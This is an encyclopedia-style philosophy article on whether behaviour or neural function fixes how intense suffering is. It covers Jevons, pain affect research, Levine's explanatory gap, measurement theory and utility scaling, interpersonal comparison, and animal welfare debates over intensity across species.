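# The Explanatory Gap for the Intensity of Suffering

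## The question and the ideas it needs

The explanatory gap for the intensity of suffering is a problem in the philosophy of mind. It concerns how strong a pain or pleasure is for the creature that has it, and whether the creature's behaviour or the workings of its nervous system determine that strength. Philosophers have long asked why a working brain should feel anything at all, while this problem is about how much it feels. It matters because comparing the welfare of different people or species requires some idea of how much each of them feels.

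Two dogs have the same injury to the same leg. Both flinch when a vet touches the paw, both limp, and both leave their food, but one is in agony and the other feels a twinge. Ordinarily the difference would show somewhere. The dog with the twinge would walk across the yard for a bowl of meat, and the dog in agony would stay where it was. But suppose that everything the dog with the twinge feels is a hundredth as strong as in the other dog, including its pain, its hunger, its pleasure in meat and its fear of the vet. Whatever outweighs the pain in one dog would then outweigh it in the other, and the two might make the same choices all their lives, though one of them suffered a hundred times as much. This kind of difference is called a uniform rescaling, which multiplies the felt intensity of all of a being's experiences, good and bad, by one positive number.

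In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the economist William Stanley Jevons wanted to build economics on quantities of pleasure and pain, and expected readers to object that nobody can measure a feeling. He granted that people can hardly form the idea of a unit of pleasure, but argued that they need units only when they cannot compare two quantities directly, and that they compare their own feelings directly whenever they make a choice. He saw no way, however, to compare one person's feelings with another's. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and if the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, Jevons wrote, "we should never be able to discover the difference".

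Jevons compared the will to a pendulum and the mind to a balance. In the first comparison, economists can estimate feelings by their effect on decisions, just as physicists measure gravity by its effect on a pendulum. This works for gravity because a pendulum swings more slowly where gravity is weaker. But a balance tips the same way on the Moon as on Earth, because the pull on both pans shrinks in the same proportion. The two dogs' choices are like the tipping of the balance, in that they show which feeling is stronger but not how strong either one is.

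This doubt did not affect Jevons's economics, which compares motives only within a single mind, and mostly at the margin, where a buyer would get as much pleasure from a little more of a good as from the money it costs. In the twentieth century, the doubt became a rule of method. In *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, Levy and Peart (2016) ask what economics lost as a result. They cite Lionel Robbins, who denied that comparisons of well-being between people had scientific standing, and P. H. Wicksteed, who shared Jevons's doubts about the science but described people who make such comparisons easily. An economist can perhaps do without these comparisons, but a vet with two dogs and one dose of painkiller has to judge which dog is suffering more.

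### Valence and felt intensity

Felt intensity is how strong an experience is for the one who has it. It differs from the strength of the experience's cause and from how long the experience lasts. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, listed intensity first among the things that make a pleasure or pain greater or less, before duration, certainty and nearness in time, and Jevons adopted his list.

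In 1979, the International Association for the Study of Pain also defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that people associate with actual or possible damage to the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* points out that someone who reports a sharp pain in the hand can be right even if nothing is wrong with the hand. Measuring an injury is therefore not the same as measuring the pain.

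Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience. Nausea, grief and fear have negative valence, and pain normally does too. In *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare*, Shevlin uses "suffering" for conscious states that feel bad to whoever is in them, and leaves open whether some unconscious states also have negative valence. On this usage, a mild headache counts as a small amount of suffering.

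Unpleasant states come in degrees, and a creature can usually compare its own. A patient can weigh a foul-smelling medicine against an injection and pick the less unpleasant one. Animals seem to do something similar. Shevlin cites rats that give up the dark chamber they normally prefer for a bright one if that spares an injured paw from being prodded. These comparisons concern relative intensity, which is how strong an experience is compared with the same being's other experiences. Absolute intensity is how strong an experience is in itself, on a scale that would apply to every being. The two dogs match in every relative intensity but differ a hundredfold in absolute intensity, if absolute intensity exists, which some philosophers deny.

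### The strength of a sensation and its unpleasantness

"How strong is the pain?" can mean how intense the bodily sensation is, such as the burning, pressure or throbbing, or how bad it feels, called its unpleasantness. The two mostly rise and fall together, and *Pain and the emotional brain* (2023) notes that people's ratings of them often correlate highly. The best evidence that they are distinct comes from cases in which one changes and the other does not.

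In the best-known experiment, reported in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to try to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing how intense it seemed. Their highly hypnotisable volunteers held a hand in water at either a neutral 35°C or a painful 47°C, according to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*. The researchers hypnotised them, suggested that the pain would feel more or less unpleasant, and scanned their brains with positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow. Ratings of unpleasantness changed with the suggestions, but ratings of intensity did not. Activity also changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, but did not change significantly in the primary somatosensory cortex, which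 maps sensations from the body.

In a companion experiment, *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, Hofbauer and colleagues gave hypnotic suggestions that the sensation itself would be stronger or weaker, and this time activity changed in the somatosensory cortex. The earlier suggestions had changed only unpleasantness, but Rainville's summary, *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998), reports that suggestions about intensity changed both intensity and unpleasantness in parallel. Rainville took this as a sign of successive stages, in which the sensation comes first and contributes to the unpleasantness, so changing the sensation also changes the unpleasantness, but not the reverse.

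Drug studies suggest that ratings of intensity and unpleasantness can change separately, but their results are less orderly. Gracely, McGrath and Dubner (1979), in *Narcotic Analgesia*, applied painful electrical pulses to people's tooth pulp and had them describe the sensation and its unpleasantness with separate sets of words. The opioid fentanyl lowered the intensity of the sensation but left its unpleasantness unchanged. This fits badly with Rainville's stages, which imply that a weaker sensation should have been less unpleasant. Price and colleagues (1985), in *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia*, applied five-second heat stimuli of 45 to 51°C. The two lower doses of morphine reduced unpleasantness but had no reliable effect on intensity, while the highest dose reduced both. When patients with low back pain later received fentanyl, the same kind of heat became less intense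 and less unpleasant to nearly the same degree.

*The sensory and affective components of pain*, by Talbot, Madden and colleagues, reviewed experiments that used cognitive methods to try to change either the sensory or the affective component of pain without changing the other. Twelve articles met the review's criteria, and it found "no compelling evidence" that any of the attempts had succeeded. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (2026) still presents hypnosis as able to target either component, but the hypnosis result probably deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. The review does not address the separate evidence from brain damage.

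People with pain asymbolia feel pain, recognise it as pain, and do not seem to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel named the condition in 1928 after studying one such patient. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six more, four with damage only to the left side of the brain and two with damage only to the right. The damage varied in extent, but in every patient it included the insular cortex, which is folded beneath the brain's outer surface. The researchers proposed that the damage had disconnected the sensory areas from the limbic system, which plays a large part in emotion.

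*Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) sets out a dispute over what the patients have lost. The philosopher Nikola Grahek held that pain combines sensation and unpleasantness, and that these patients keep only the sensation. Klein thinks their pain is unchanged but they have stopped caring about their bodies. Clinicians have also reported patients who are indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks, which supports Klein's view because a fault confined to pain would not explain it. Asymbolia is a direct case of sensation without unpleasantness only on Grahek's reading. On both readings, though, a person can have a pain, perhaps a strong one, without being distressed by it, and some writers doubt how often even that happens.

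Suffering depends on the unpleasantness of pain. If Grahek is right, an asymbolic patient with a burnt hand has an intense sensation but does not suffer from the burn. For the two dogs, then, the quantity that matters is how bad the leg feels, however sharp or dull the sensation. The experiments cannot measure this quantity in absolute terms, because each volunteer rated their own pains against each other. Those ratings would be the same if the unpleasantness of all the volunteer's pains were multiplied by the same factor.

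### Levine's explanatory gap

The phrase "explanatory gap" comes from the philosopher Joseph Levine. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, but Polger and Sufka (2004), in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, advise reading the term "C-fibres" in philosophy as a placeholder for whatever neuroscience eventually finds.

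The statement about heat leaves nothing about heat unexplained. Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it did, such as warming the skin and making the mercury rise in thermometers. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do all this. The statement about pain also accounts for what pain does. When sharp metal pierces the skin, it excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off movements of avoidance. But the ordinary idea of pain also includes how it feels, and Levine could find nothing about the firing of C-fibres that explains why it should feel this way rather than another. Defining pain as a functional state, by its typical causes and effects, did not help, because one can still ask why a state with those causes and effects should feel the way pain does.

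Levine adapted an argument of Saul Kripke's and deliberately weakened it. Kripke held that pain cannot be the firing of C-fibres, since it seems possible to have one without the other. Levine replied that what seems possible may not be. Pain might really be the firing of C-fibres, and materialism, the view that everything is physical, might be true, but we lack an explanation of why C-fibre firing feels as it does. He also drew a conclusion about knowledge. Aliens might behave as people do when hurt but have a hydraulic nervous system, with "D-valves" where humans have C-fibres. Human pain could then be the firing of C-fibres specifically, or it could be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, whichever a creature happens to have. Levine could think of no evidence that would decide between these. The missing explanation would decide it by showing which features of the firing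 matter.

One possible reply is that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists accept the gravitational constant without deriving it from anything deeper. Levine accepted this for the constant but thought it odd to find brute facts again in something as complicated as a nervous system. Polger and Sufka reply instead that a true identity is necessarily true, so anyone with good grounds for identifying pain with a brain process has all the explanation there is. They think these grounds could come from describing the structure of experience in detail and matching it to structure in the brain, within a wider biological theory, much as chemists came to identify water with H₂O.

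### A gap about amount

Suppose their programme succeeds and explains why a certain pattern of firing feels like pain and not like a tickle. That would still leave open why the same pattern might be agony in one animal and a twinge in another. At first this seems the easier question, because pain and firing rates both come in degrees, and more of one might simply mean more of the other.

A small piece of algebra shows the trouble. Let *f* be the rate of firing and *I* the intensity of the pain, and suppose that the two are proportional:

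*I* = *k* × *f*

If one injury produces twice the firing of another, it hurts twice as much, whatever the value of *k*, because the constant cancels out of every comparison between two pains in the same animal. If the same *k* links firing to feeling for the animal's pleasures, it also cancels out of comparisons between pains and pleasures. A dog with a large *k* and a dog with a small one therefore have the same structure of experience, meaning the order of their feelings and the ratios between them. Matching the structure of experience to the structure of the brain could explain all the relative intensities but not the absolute level, unless the wider theory also fixed *k*. The gravitational constant is a poor precedent for *k* because physicists can measure it by its effects.

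The puzzle also differs from the inverted colour spectrum, an older thought experiment that Levine discusses. There, two people sort fruit and name colours alike, but a ripe apple gives one of them the experience that a ripe cucumber gives the other. The swap goes unnoticed only if the relations among the colours look the same afterwards. A uniform rescaling multiplies the intensity of every feeling by the same number, so the proportions are preserved automatically. A burn still feels like a burn, bad feelings stay bad and good ones stay good. Swapping colour experiences leaves nobody worse off, but a dog whose every pain is a hundred times stronger may be very much worse off, even if its pleasures are stronger to match.

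### Ignorance, missing explanation and real variation

Three claims about absolute intensity are easy to run together:

- Nobody can know how strong a being's experiences are in absolute terms.
- Nobody can explain why a given physical or functional state has the absolute intensity it has.
- Absolute intensity can really vary between beings whose functional organisation is the same.

Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects that links a system's inputs, inner states and outputs. Jevons asserted the claim about knowledge. Levine's argument is about the quality of pain. Applied to the strength of pain, it supports the claim about explanation and, through the case of the aliens, the claim about knowledge. Neither Jevons nor Levine showed that intensity varies while functional organisation stays fixed.

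Each claim could be true without some of the others. If the intensity of pain is identical to some functional quantity in the nervous system, then two beings with the same functional organisation must feel pain equally strongly, and the claim about variation is false. People might still not know which quantity it is, and so be unable to say how much a given animal suffers. If people instead discovered a reliable law that gave the intensity for every brain state, they would know absolute intensities, but they could not explain them if the law were a brute fact. A sceptic might say that absolute intensity does not exist. Then the claim about variation is again false, and there is no fact about absolute intensity for people to be ignorant of. Jevons's text does not fit neatly with any of these positions. He allowed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, which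 assumes a common scale, but two sentences later he doubted that any "common denominator of feeling" was possible.

Much of the dispute is about whether anything justifies inferring that the intensity of suffering could vary from the fact that we cannot tell how intense it is. Even if no test could tell a dog in agony from a mildly troubled one, it would not follow that both kinds of dog are possible. The reason is the one Levine gave against Kripke, that a person's failure to rule something out reflects the limits of what that person knows and does not show that the thing is possible.

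As described, the two dogs share only their behaviour. A physiologist might find quite different internal mechanisms in each, and might reasonably take that as a clue to how much each one feels. The harder case is a functional duplicate, which has the same fine-grained functional organisation as another system but may be made of different material. Someone can hold that behaviour doesn't settle absolute intensity and still deny that a functional duplicate could feel less than the original.

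## What choices can reveal about the strength of feelings

A choice between two certain outcomes shows which one the chooser prefers, but not by how much. Choices among risky outcomes also reveal something about the proportions between the chooser's feelings, as when an animal will risk a burn for food only if the risk is small enough. Measurement theory gives the exact limits of what can be inferred from such choices.

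### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. According to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the members debated for seven years and still disagreed, mainly about the meaning of "measurement". Stevens, a psychologist who studied hearing, proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, made the scheme more precise and included the absolute scale, which permits no change.

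| Scale | Permitted change to the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, ranked by which scratches which |
| Interval | x′ = a·x + b, with a above zero | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = a·x, with a above zero | Length in inches or feet |
| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room |

A geologist could relabel minerals ranked 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 300 without losing information, because only the order counts. With temperatures, the size of the differences counts too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this stays true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. With lengths, "twice as long" does make sense, because it holds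 in any unit.

Despite its name, absolute intensity does not need an absolute scale. Mass has only a ratio scale, since grams and pounds are both conventions, yet one person can weigh more than another. Suppes and Zinnes give the example that Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen, which means the same in any unit. The comparison makes sense because the same set of weights could have been used to weigh both novelists. Comparing the feelings of two beings would likewise require one unit that applies to both, but that unit could be a convention.

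### What gambles add

Choices between guaranteed outcomes give only an ordinal scale. Choices between gambles can reveal more, under the conditions of a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) summarises these conditions. The chooser must be able to rank every gamble. Its preferences must satisfy independence, so that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which it prefers. They must also be continuous, so that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If these conditions hold, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the chooser always picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by the chances.

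The theorem also says how far the choices fix these numbers. If *u* describes the choices, then so does

*u′* = *a*·*u* + *b*, with *a* above zero,

and nothing else does. Half of this is easy to see. Changing every utility in this way changes the average for every gamble in the same way, so the better gamble stays better. For the other half, let A be the best outcome, C the worst and B something in between. Suppose the animal is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with chance *p* of A and chance 1 − *p* of C. Then

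*u*(B) = *p*·*u*(A) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(C).

Any other set of utilities that fits the same choices must satisfy the same equation. Once someone has picked numbers for A and C, the animal's choices determine the number for everything else. Those two numbers fix the zero and the unit, so utilities form an interval scale, like Celsius.

The theorem does not require the animal to have numbers in its head. Luce, in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, insists that a utility scale belongs to the scientist who describes the behaviour, not to the decision maker. We can infer feelings from utilities only if we assume that the animal chooses according to how strongly it expects to feel.

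### Food, a pinprick and a burn

Suppose an animal accepts an offer if the feelings it would bring total more than 0 on average. Suppose also that good and bad feelings add up, as Bentham thought, and that doing nothing counts as 0. The pleasure of eating some food has a strength of +4, the pain of a pinprick −1 and the pain of a burn −10.

| Offer | Original values | Everything × 0.01 | Only the burn changed, to −5 |
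|---|---|---|---|
| Food with a pinprick | +3, accepts | +0.03, accepts | +3, accepts |
| Food with a burn | −6, refuses | −0.06, refuses | −1, refuses |
| Food with a half chance of a burn | −1, refuses | −0.01, refuses | +1.5, accepts |

In the third row, half of −10 is −5, which outweighs the food. Multiplying everything by 0.01 shrinks the food and the burn by the same proportion, so every total keeps its sign and the animal makes the same choices. An experimenter could vary the chance of a burn to find the point where the animal gives up the food. That point is 40 per cent for both sets of values, because 4 is 40 per cent of 10 and 0.04 is 40 per cent of 0.1.

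If we weaken only the burn, the animal still ranks the experiences food, nothing, pinprick, burn, and makes the same choices whenever the outcome is certain. But half of −5 is only −2.5, so it now accepts the gamble, and keeps accepting it until the chance of a burn reaches 80 per cent. Two animals can therefore rank all their experiences alike and still make different choices, because the ratios between their feelings differ. If the ratios are the same too, the animals will respond to all of these offers in the same way.

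A weakening of feeling therefore stays hidden in an animal's choices only if it weakens all the animal's feelings in the same proportion, as Jevons required with his phrase "a like ratio in all directions". A drug that halved the animal's pains but left its pleasures alone would change which gambles it accepted, and so would a condition that weakened every feeling except fear.

Attitudes to risk complicate the example. An animal might refuse the gamble because it dislikes uncertainty, not because the burn would feel so bad. A utility scale derived from gambles is in principle different from a scale of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice* sets out the conditions under which they coincide. If they don't coincide, the 40 per cent threshold no longer shows that the burn is two and a half times as strong as the pleasure of the food. A uniform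 rescaling of the animal's feelings could also change its choices. If the animal is more cautious when the feelings at stake are large, shrinking all its feelings would make it more willing to gamble, unless its caution changed to match.

### When choices are noisy

Real animals don't make the same choice every time, and this inconsistency seems at first to reveal how strong their feelings are. The better one option is than the other, the more consistently they choose it. If all an animal's feelings shrank, the differences between them would shrink too, so its choices should become less consistent.

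A common formula for the chance of choosing the better of two options is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*·*d*)),

where *d* is the difference in value between them and *β* is the sensitivity of choice to that difference. Suppose the animal can have the food with a pinprick, worth +3, or a smaller meal worth +1. Then *d* is 2. If *β* is 1, the animal picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. Now make all its feelings a tenth as strong. The difference falls to 0.2, and the animal picks the better option only 55 per cent of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. But if *β* also rises from 1 to 10, the figure goes back to 88 per cent.

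This works because *β* and *d* enter the formula only as a product. An experimenter who records 88 per cent can calculate that *β*·*d* is 2, but cannot tell whether *β* is 1 and *d* is 2, or *β* is 10 and *d* is 0.2. Economists who fit this model to data usually set the sensitivity, *β*, to 1, since the choices cannot determine it. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that this does not mean the sensitivity does not exist.

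The older Bradley-Terry-Luce rule, which Suppes and Zinnes describe, has the same limitation. It gives each option a positive "response strength" *v* and sets the chance of choosing *a* over *b* at *v*(*a*) / (*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)). Doubling every *v* leaves the chances unchanged, so choices fix response strengths only up to a positive multiplier. The two rules agree if *v* is exp(*β*·*u*), and doubling every *v* then adds the same constant to every *u*. This doesn't change the unit of *u*, which is what matters for feelings, and choices still can't separate that unit from *β*.

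Noisy choices can look the same when feelings are weaker if *β* rises to compensate, but whether a nervous system would ever compensate in this way depends partly on where the noise comes from. If the feelings themselves fluctuate from moment to moment, making them all a tenth as strong also shrinks the fluctuations to a tenth, and *β* rises tenfold without any other change. If the noise arises later, such as in turning a preference into a movement, something else has to reduce the noise or amplify the signal to keep the choices the same. An animal with weaker feelings would then differ internally from one with stronger feelings, and a physiologist might be able to find the difference.

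Nervous systems adjust their sensitivity to match the sizes of the values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) examined cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region just above the eyes, whose activity tracks the value of offered goods. These cells adapt to the range of values available, so they can make use of their responses whether that range is small or large. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt, 2024) found that artificial neural networks adapt similarly when units with a limited range of responses adjust to lose as little information as possible. This makes compensation biologically plausible. But the cells adapt to the offers in front of the animal, and neither study shows whether the animal's feelings grow or shrink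 as they do.

Psychiatrists meet a similar ambiguity in anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. Patients who choose more randomly between rewards may value the rewards less, or their choices may be noisier. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* notes that in the standard formula, one change can cancel the other. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* reviews experiments, some of which found more random choices in depressed people, but the effect appeared in one kind of meta-analysis and not in another. According to *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, it is still unclear how reported anhedonia relates to behaviour towards rewards. Anhedonia affects pleasure in particular, so it is not a uniform rescaling of feelings. But if a loss that patients can describe is hard to find in their choices, a uniform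 reduction in all their feelings should be even harder to find.

Some researchers hope to use the noise in choices by taking the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a being can reliably detect, as a unit of measurement. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Weighted Utilitarianism* that real choice data contain enough information, at least in principle, to compare differences in utility between people.

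### The zero between good and bad

The choices in the food example leave open both the unit of feeling and the point where good feelings end and bad ones begin. The example gave doing nothing a value of 0, but the choices did not require this. If we add 20 to the value of every complete outcome, doing nothing is worth 20, food with a pinprick 23, food with a burn 14, and food with a half chance of a burn 19. The animal still accepts the first offer and refuses the other two. But an animal that eats and gets burnt now feels good on balance, though less good than if it had done nothing, while under the old values it felt bad.

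Skyrms and Narens try to find a natural zero by using time in place of chance, an idea they take from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. They treat an hour spent two-thirds at one intensity and one-third at another like a gamble with chances of two-thirds and one-third. When episodes follow one another, their values add up as lengths do. An episode that lasts no time must be worth nothing, however intense, so the scale has a natural zero. A feeling is neutral if a stretch of it is worth the same as no episode. This turns the interval scale into a ratio scale, but the unit is still arbitrary. If every feeling were a hundredth as strong, every episode would be worth a hundredth as much, and the order of the episodes would stay the same.

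The method idealises a good deal. It assumes that the order of feelings within an episode doesn't matter, though most people would rather have dessert after the main course. Skyrms and Narens reply on behalf of Bentham's followers that the order of the courses affects how pleasant each one is. They also grant that some of the mathematical conditions are psychologically doubtful. It is also hard to see how an experimenter could get an animal to compare an hour of mild hunger with no hour at all. Most choices are between one experience and another, and an animal's ordinary state may already be slightly pleasant or unpleasant.

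A zero point that all beings share would allow some comparisons between them. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, a review of Narens and Skyrms's book of the same title, Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023) point out that if one person feels pleasure and another feels displeasure, the first certainly feels more pleasure than the second. They argue that such "fixed points" also allow some comparisons of differences. Suppose one person likes Marmite and is neutral about margarine, while another hates Marmite and likes margarine as much as the first likes Marmite. The difference in how much they like the two foods must then be larger for the second person.

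The argument is valid, but it relies on the words "just as much", which already compare the strength of two people's likings. The zero alone would not give the result. The zero also does not help with the two dogs, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a good feeling into a bad one. Whatever feels bad to one dog feels bad to the other, and the fixed points do not show which dog feels worse.

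### Agreement between people

Married people seem to compare their feelings all the time. One gives up an evening out because it means more to the other, and they usually agree about which of them cares more. The economist I. M. D. Little thought it nonsense to suppose that a man who seemed miserable to everyone who knew him well might be the happiest of men. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, quote Little and accept that people come to agree about such comparisons, but deny that this agreement is good evidence that there is a fact about whose feelings are stronger.

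Suppose Adam and Eve are deciding who should wash up. Adam minds it by 3 on his own scale and Eve minds it by 2 on hers. If both treat one of her units as equal to one of his, they will agree that Adam minds more. If both treat one of her units as worth two of his, her 2 becomes 4, and they will agree that Eve minds more. Narens and Luce prove that the two will agree about every comparison if Adam converts Eve's utilities to his scale by any rule that preserves their order and Eve uses the same rule in reverse.

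Asking more questions narrows the possible rules but doesn't single one out. Adam and Eve could also ask which arrangement benefits the two of them most in total. If they calculate this by adding their utilities, and also agree on the answer, only rules of the form *a*·*u* + *b* remain, and the multiplier *a* is still free. Narens and Luce did find formulas for joint benefit that leave only one rule. One of them is *x* + *y* + *x*²*y*², where *x* and *y* are the two utilities. But this formula can't reveal the true rule, because which arrangement it ranks highest depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Doubling *x* and *y* doubles the first two terms but makes the last one sixteen times as large.

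Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, describe how couples might reach agreement. Say Adam starts by counting one of Eve's units as worth 1 of his, while Eve thinks it is worth 4. After each quarrel, Adam moves an eighth of the way towards Eve's figure and Eve moves a quarter of the way towards his. The gap shrinks to five eighths of its previous size each time, so after ten quarrels it is below 1 per cent of the original, and their figures converge on 2. If Adam had moved a quarter of the way each time and Eve an eighth, they would have converged on 3. Narens and Skyrms prove that a large class of such processes ends in agreement, and the agreed figure depends on where the couple start and how each gives way.

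If stubbornness can decide the outcome, agreement is weak evidence of a shared unit. Such a unit could still exist, because two people correcting each other's mistakes about a real quantity would also come to agree. Narens and Luce proposed a test with three people who settle their rates in separate pairs. If one of Eve's units is worth two of Adam's, and one of Adam's is worth two of Susanne's, then one of Eve's should be worth four of Susanne's. But Eve and Susanne might settle on three. Narens and Luce expected to find such inconsistencies, but Narens and Skyrms later wrote that the data were hard to find. An inconsistency would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean either that the rates are conventions or that people are bad at estimating something real.

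### The Utility Monster and the missing unit

Without a shared unit, adding up the welfare of different beings gives answers that depend on the scale used for each. Skyrms and Narens illustrate this with Peter, who gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, and Paul, who gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both options total 7. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 doesn't change how his own feelings compare with each other, but it makes the total for A higher, at 502 to 403.

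Multiplying the two people's numbers together avoids the problem. The products are 10 for A and 12 for B before the change, and 1,000 and 1,200 after it, so B ranks higher both times. But the product rule has serious faults. If everyone is in pain, it ranks pains of 1 and 20 as better than pains of 5 and 5, because 20 is less than 25, and so it favours concentrating suffering on one person. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible rule for cases where some people feel good on balance and others feel bad. Bykvist and Gustafsson add that, when there is risk, one version of the rule ranks an even chance of 9 each or 1 each above a certain 6 each, although this lowers everyone's average from 6 to 5.

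As a problem for utilitarianism, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a Utility Monster, a creature that gets so much more out of everything than people do that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. Skyrms and Narens argue that the example needs a non-arbitrary unit, because it compares the size of the monster's gains with that of other people's losses. They contrast it with Derek Parfit's argument about huge populations whose lives are "barely worth living", which needs a non-arbitrary zero. Their time-based scale has such a zero but no such unit, so they call the monster's supposed advantage meaningless on that scale.

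A person whose every feeling was a thousand times as strong as normal would make ordinary choices, so a scale based on choices alone could never identify them. The idea of such a person still makes sense if felt intensity is real and has a common unit that choices don't reveal. Someone who thinks choices fully determine intensity will reject the idea.

A limit on how strong feelings can get would not supply the missing unit, because the limit may differ from one being to another. Suppose we give every being's worst possible feeling the value −100 and its best possible feeling +100. If the worst agony one dog can feel is a hundred times as strong as the worst another dog can feel, both agonies still get the value −100. Narens and Skyrms assume that Adam and Eve each have a best and a worst outcome, and the couple still have to settle how Eve's whole range compares with Adam's.

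A ceiling that was the same for all beings in absolute terms would limit how far a being's feelings could be scaled up without changing its choices, but not how far they could be scaled down. Suppose no feeling can be stronger than 10, and double everything in the food example. The food rises to +8, while the burn is already at the limit and stays at −10. The animal now accepts the half chance of a burn, since 8 − 5 is +3. If everything were halved instead, the ceiling would have no effect and the animal's choices would stay the same.

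## The argument that behaviour leaves absolute intensity open

Multiplying all of an animal's feelings by the same number leaves its choices as they were. That is a fact about choices, and a conclusion about suffering needs two further claims, one about how feelings move an animal and one about what kinds of being are possible. In full, the argument runs:

1. Feelings guide behaviour only through their strength relative to the alternatives.
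2. Uniform rescaling keeps all relative strengths the same.
3. A being with uniformly rescaled feelings is possible.
4. So behaviour does not fix absolute intensity.

If the premises are true, no record of what the two dogs did would tell a vet which of them was in agony.

The argument also has a shorter version, about rewards and punishments. Suppose an animal always picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values *v* of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its chance *p*. Now multiply every value by the same positive number *k*:

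Σ *p*·(*k*·*v*) = *k* · Σ *p*·*v*

Every action is now worth *k* times what it was, so the ratio between the values of any two actions stays the same and the animal does the same things. This holds even if *k* is a hundredth or a billionth, so it seems that experiences could be as faint as one likes and still produce exactly the same behaviour.

Since natural selection acts on what animals do, the short version of the argument casts doubt on the idea that evolution must have made pain intense. According to *When Feeling Is Worth It*, extra intensity may make no difference to survival once an inner alarm is "loud enough", provided that the extra intensity has no disadvantages. But the short version takes premise 1 for granted, assuming that the animal compares its feelings with each other and that their strength has no other effect.

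### Relative and absolute motivation

Schukraft (2020), in *Research Summary*, asked whether some species feel more intensely than others and tentatively concluded that probably no species has only extremely faint feelings. He reasoned that the felt goodness or badness of an action motivates an animal, and that stronger feelings normally motivate it more, so an almost neutral feeling would motivate it poorly. The full report, Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, therefore calls it plausible that natural selection would not produce animals with only extremely faint feelings.

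The philosopher Michael Plant replied with a version of premise 1. He asked why two creatures should behave differently if they are the same except that one has feelings ten times as intense as the other's. A deer that loves berries and doesn't fear pain enough to run from wolves will get eaten because of the balance between its fear and its appetite. That balance doesn't show how strong either feeling is compared with another creature's.

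Schukraft answered with a distinction he admitted was crude. If motivation depends on relative intensity, the worst pain an animal can feel would be very motivating, even if it felt no worse than a mild muscle spasm feels to a human. The same pain would not motivate the animal much if motivation depends on absolute intensity. Schukraft was not sure which view was right, but he thought the relative view was "certainly a live option".

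Suppose that fish feel pain and that a hooked fish thrashes because of it. If motivation depends on absolute intensity, the thrashing is evidence that the pain is much worse than a muscle spasm, because people keep eating dinner through a muscle spasm. If motivation depends on relative intensity, the thrashing shows only that the pain is strong for that fish.

### Whether a faint feeling could drive desperate behaviour

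An animal could tear at a trap until its teeth broke because of a feeling no worse than a muscle spasm, if its hunger, tiredness and fear were all fainter still. The spasm would be its strongest feeling, and nothing would keep the animal from acting on it. This is hard to believe because in people only terrible pain does anything like this. But people have all their other feelings at full strength. Someone at dinner ignores a spasm because the food is good, the conversation is pleasant and getting up would be a nuisance.

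A violent action also does not need a violent feeling to power it. The muscles supply the energy for a leap, and a nervous system could be set to release all of it in response to a small signal, as a light touch on a switch can start a heavy motor.

Schukraft himself objected that extremely mild experiences are, by definition, almost impossible to tell from neutral ones. If the animal itself can't distinguish its pain from feeling nothing, the pain can't guide it, and premise 1 implies the same. But a feeling that a human would barely notice might be quite distinct to an animal with a narrow range of intensity. Schukraft allowed for this in his reply to Plant, where he noted that animals with different intensity ranges might be able to distinguish a similar number of levels.

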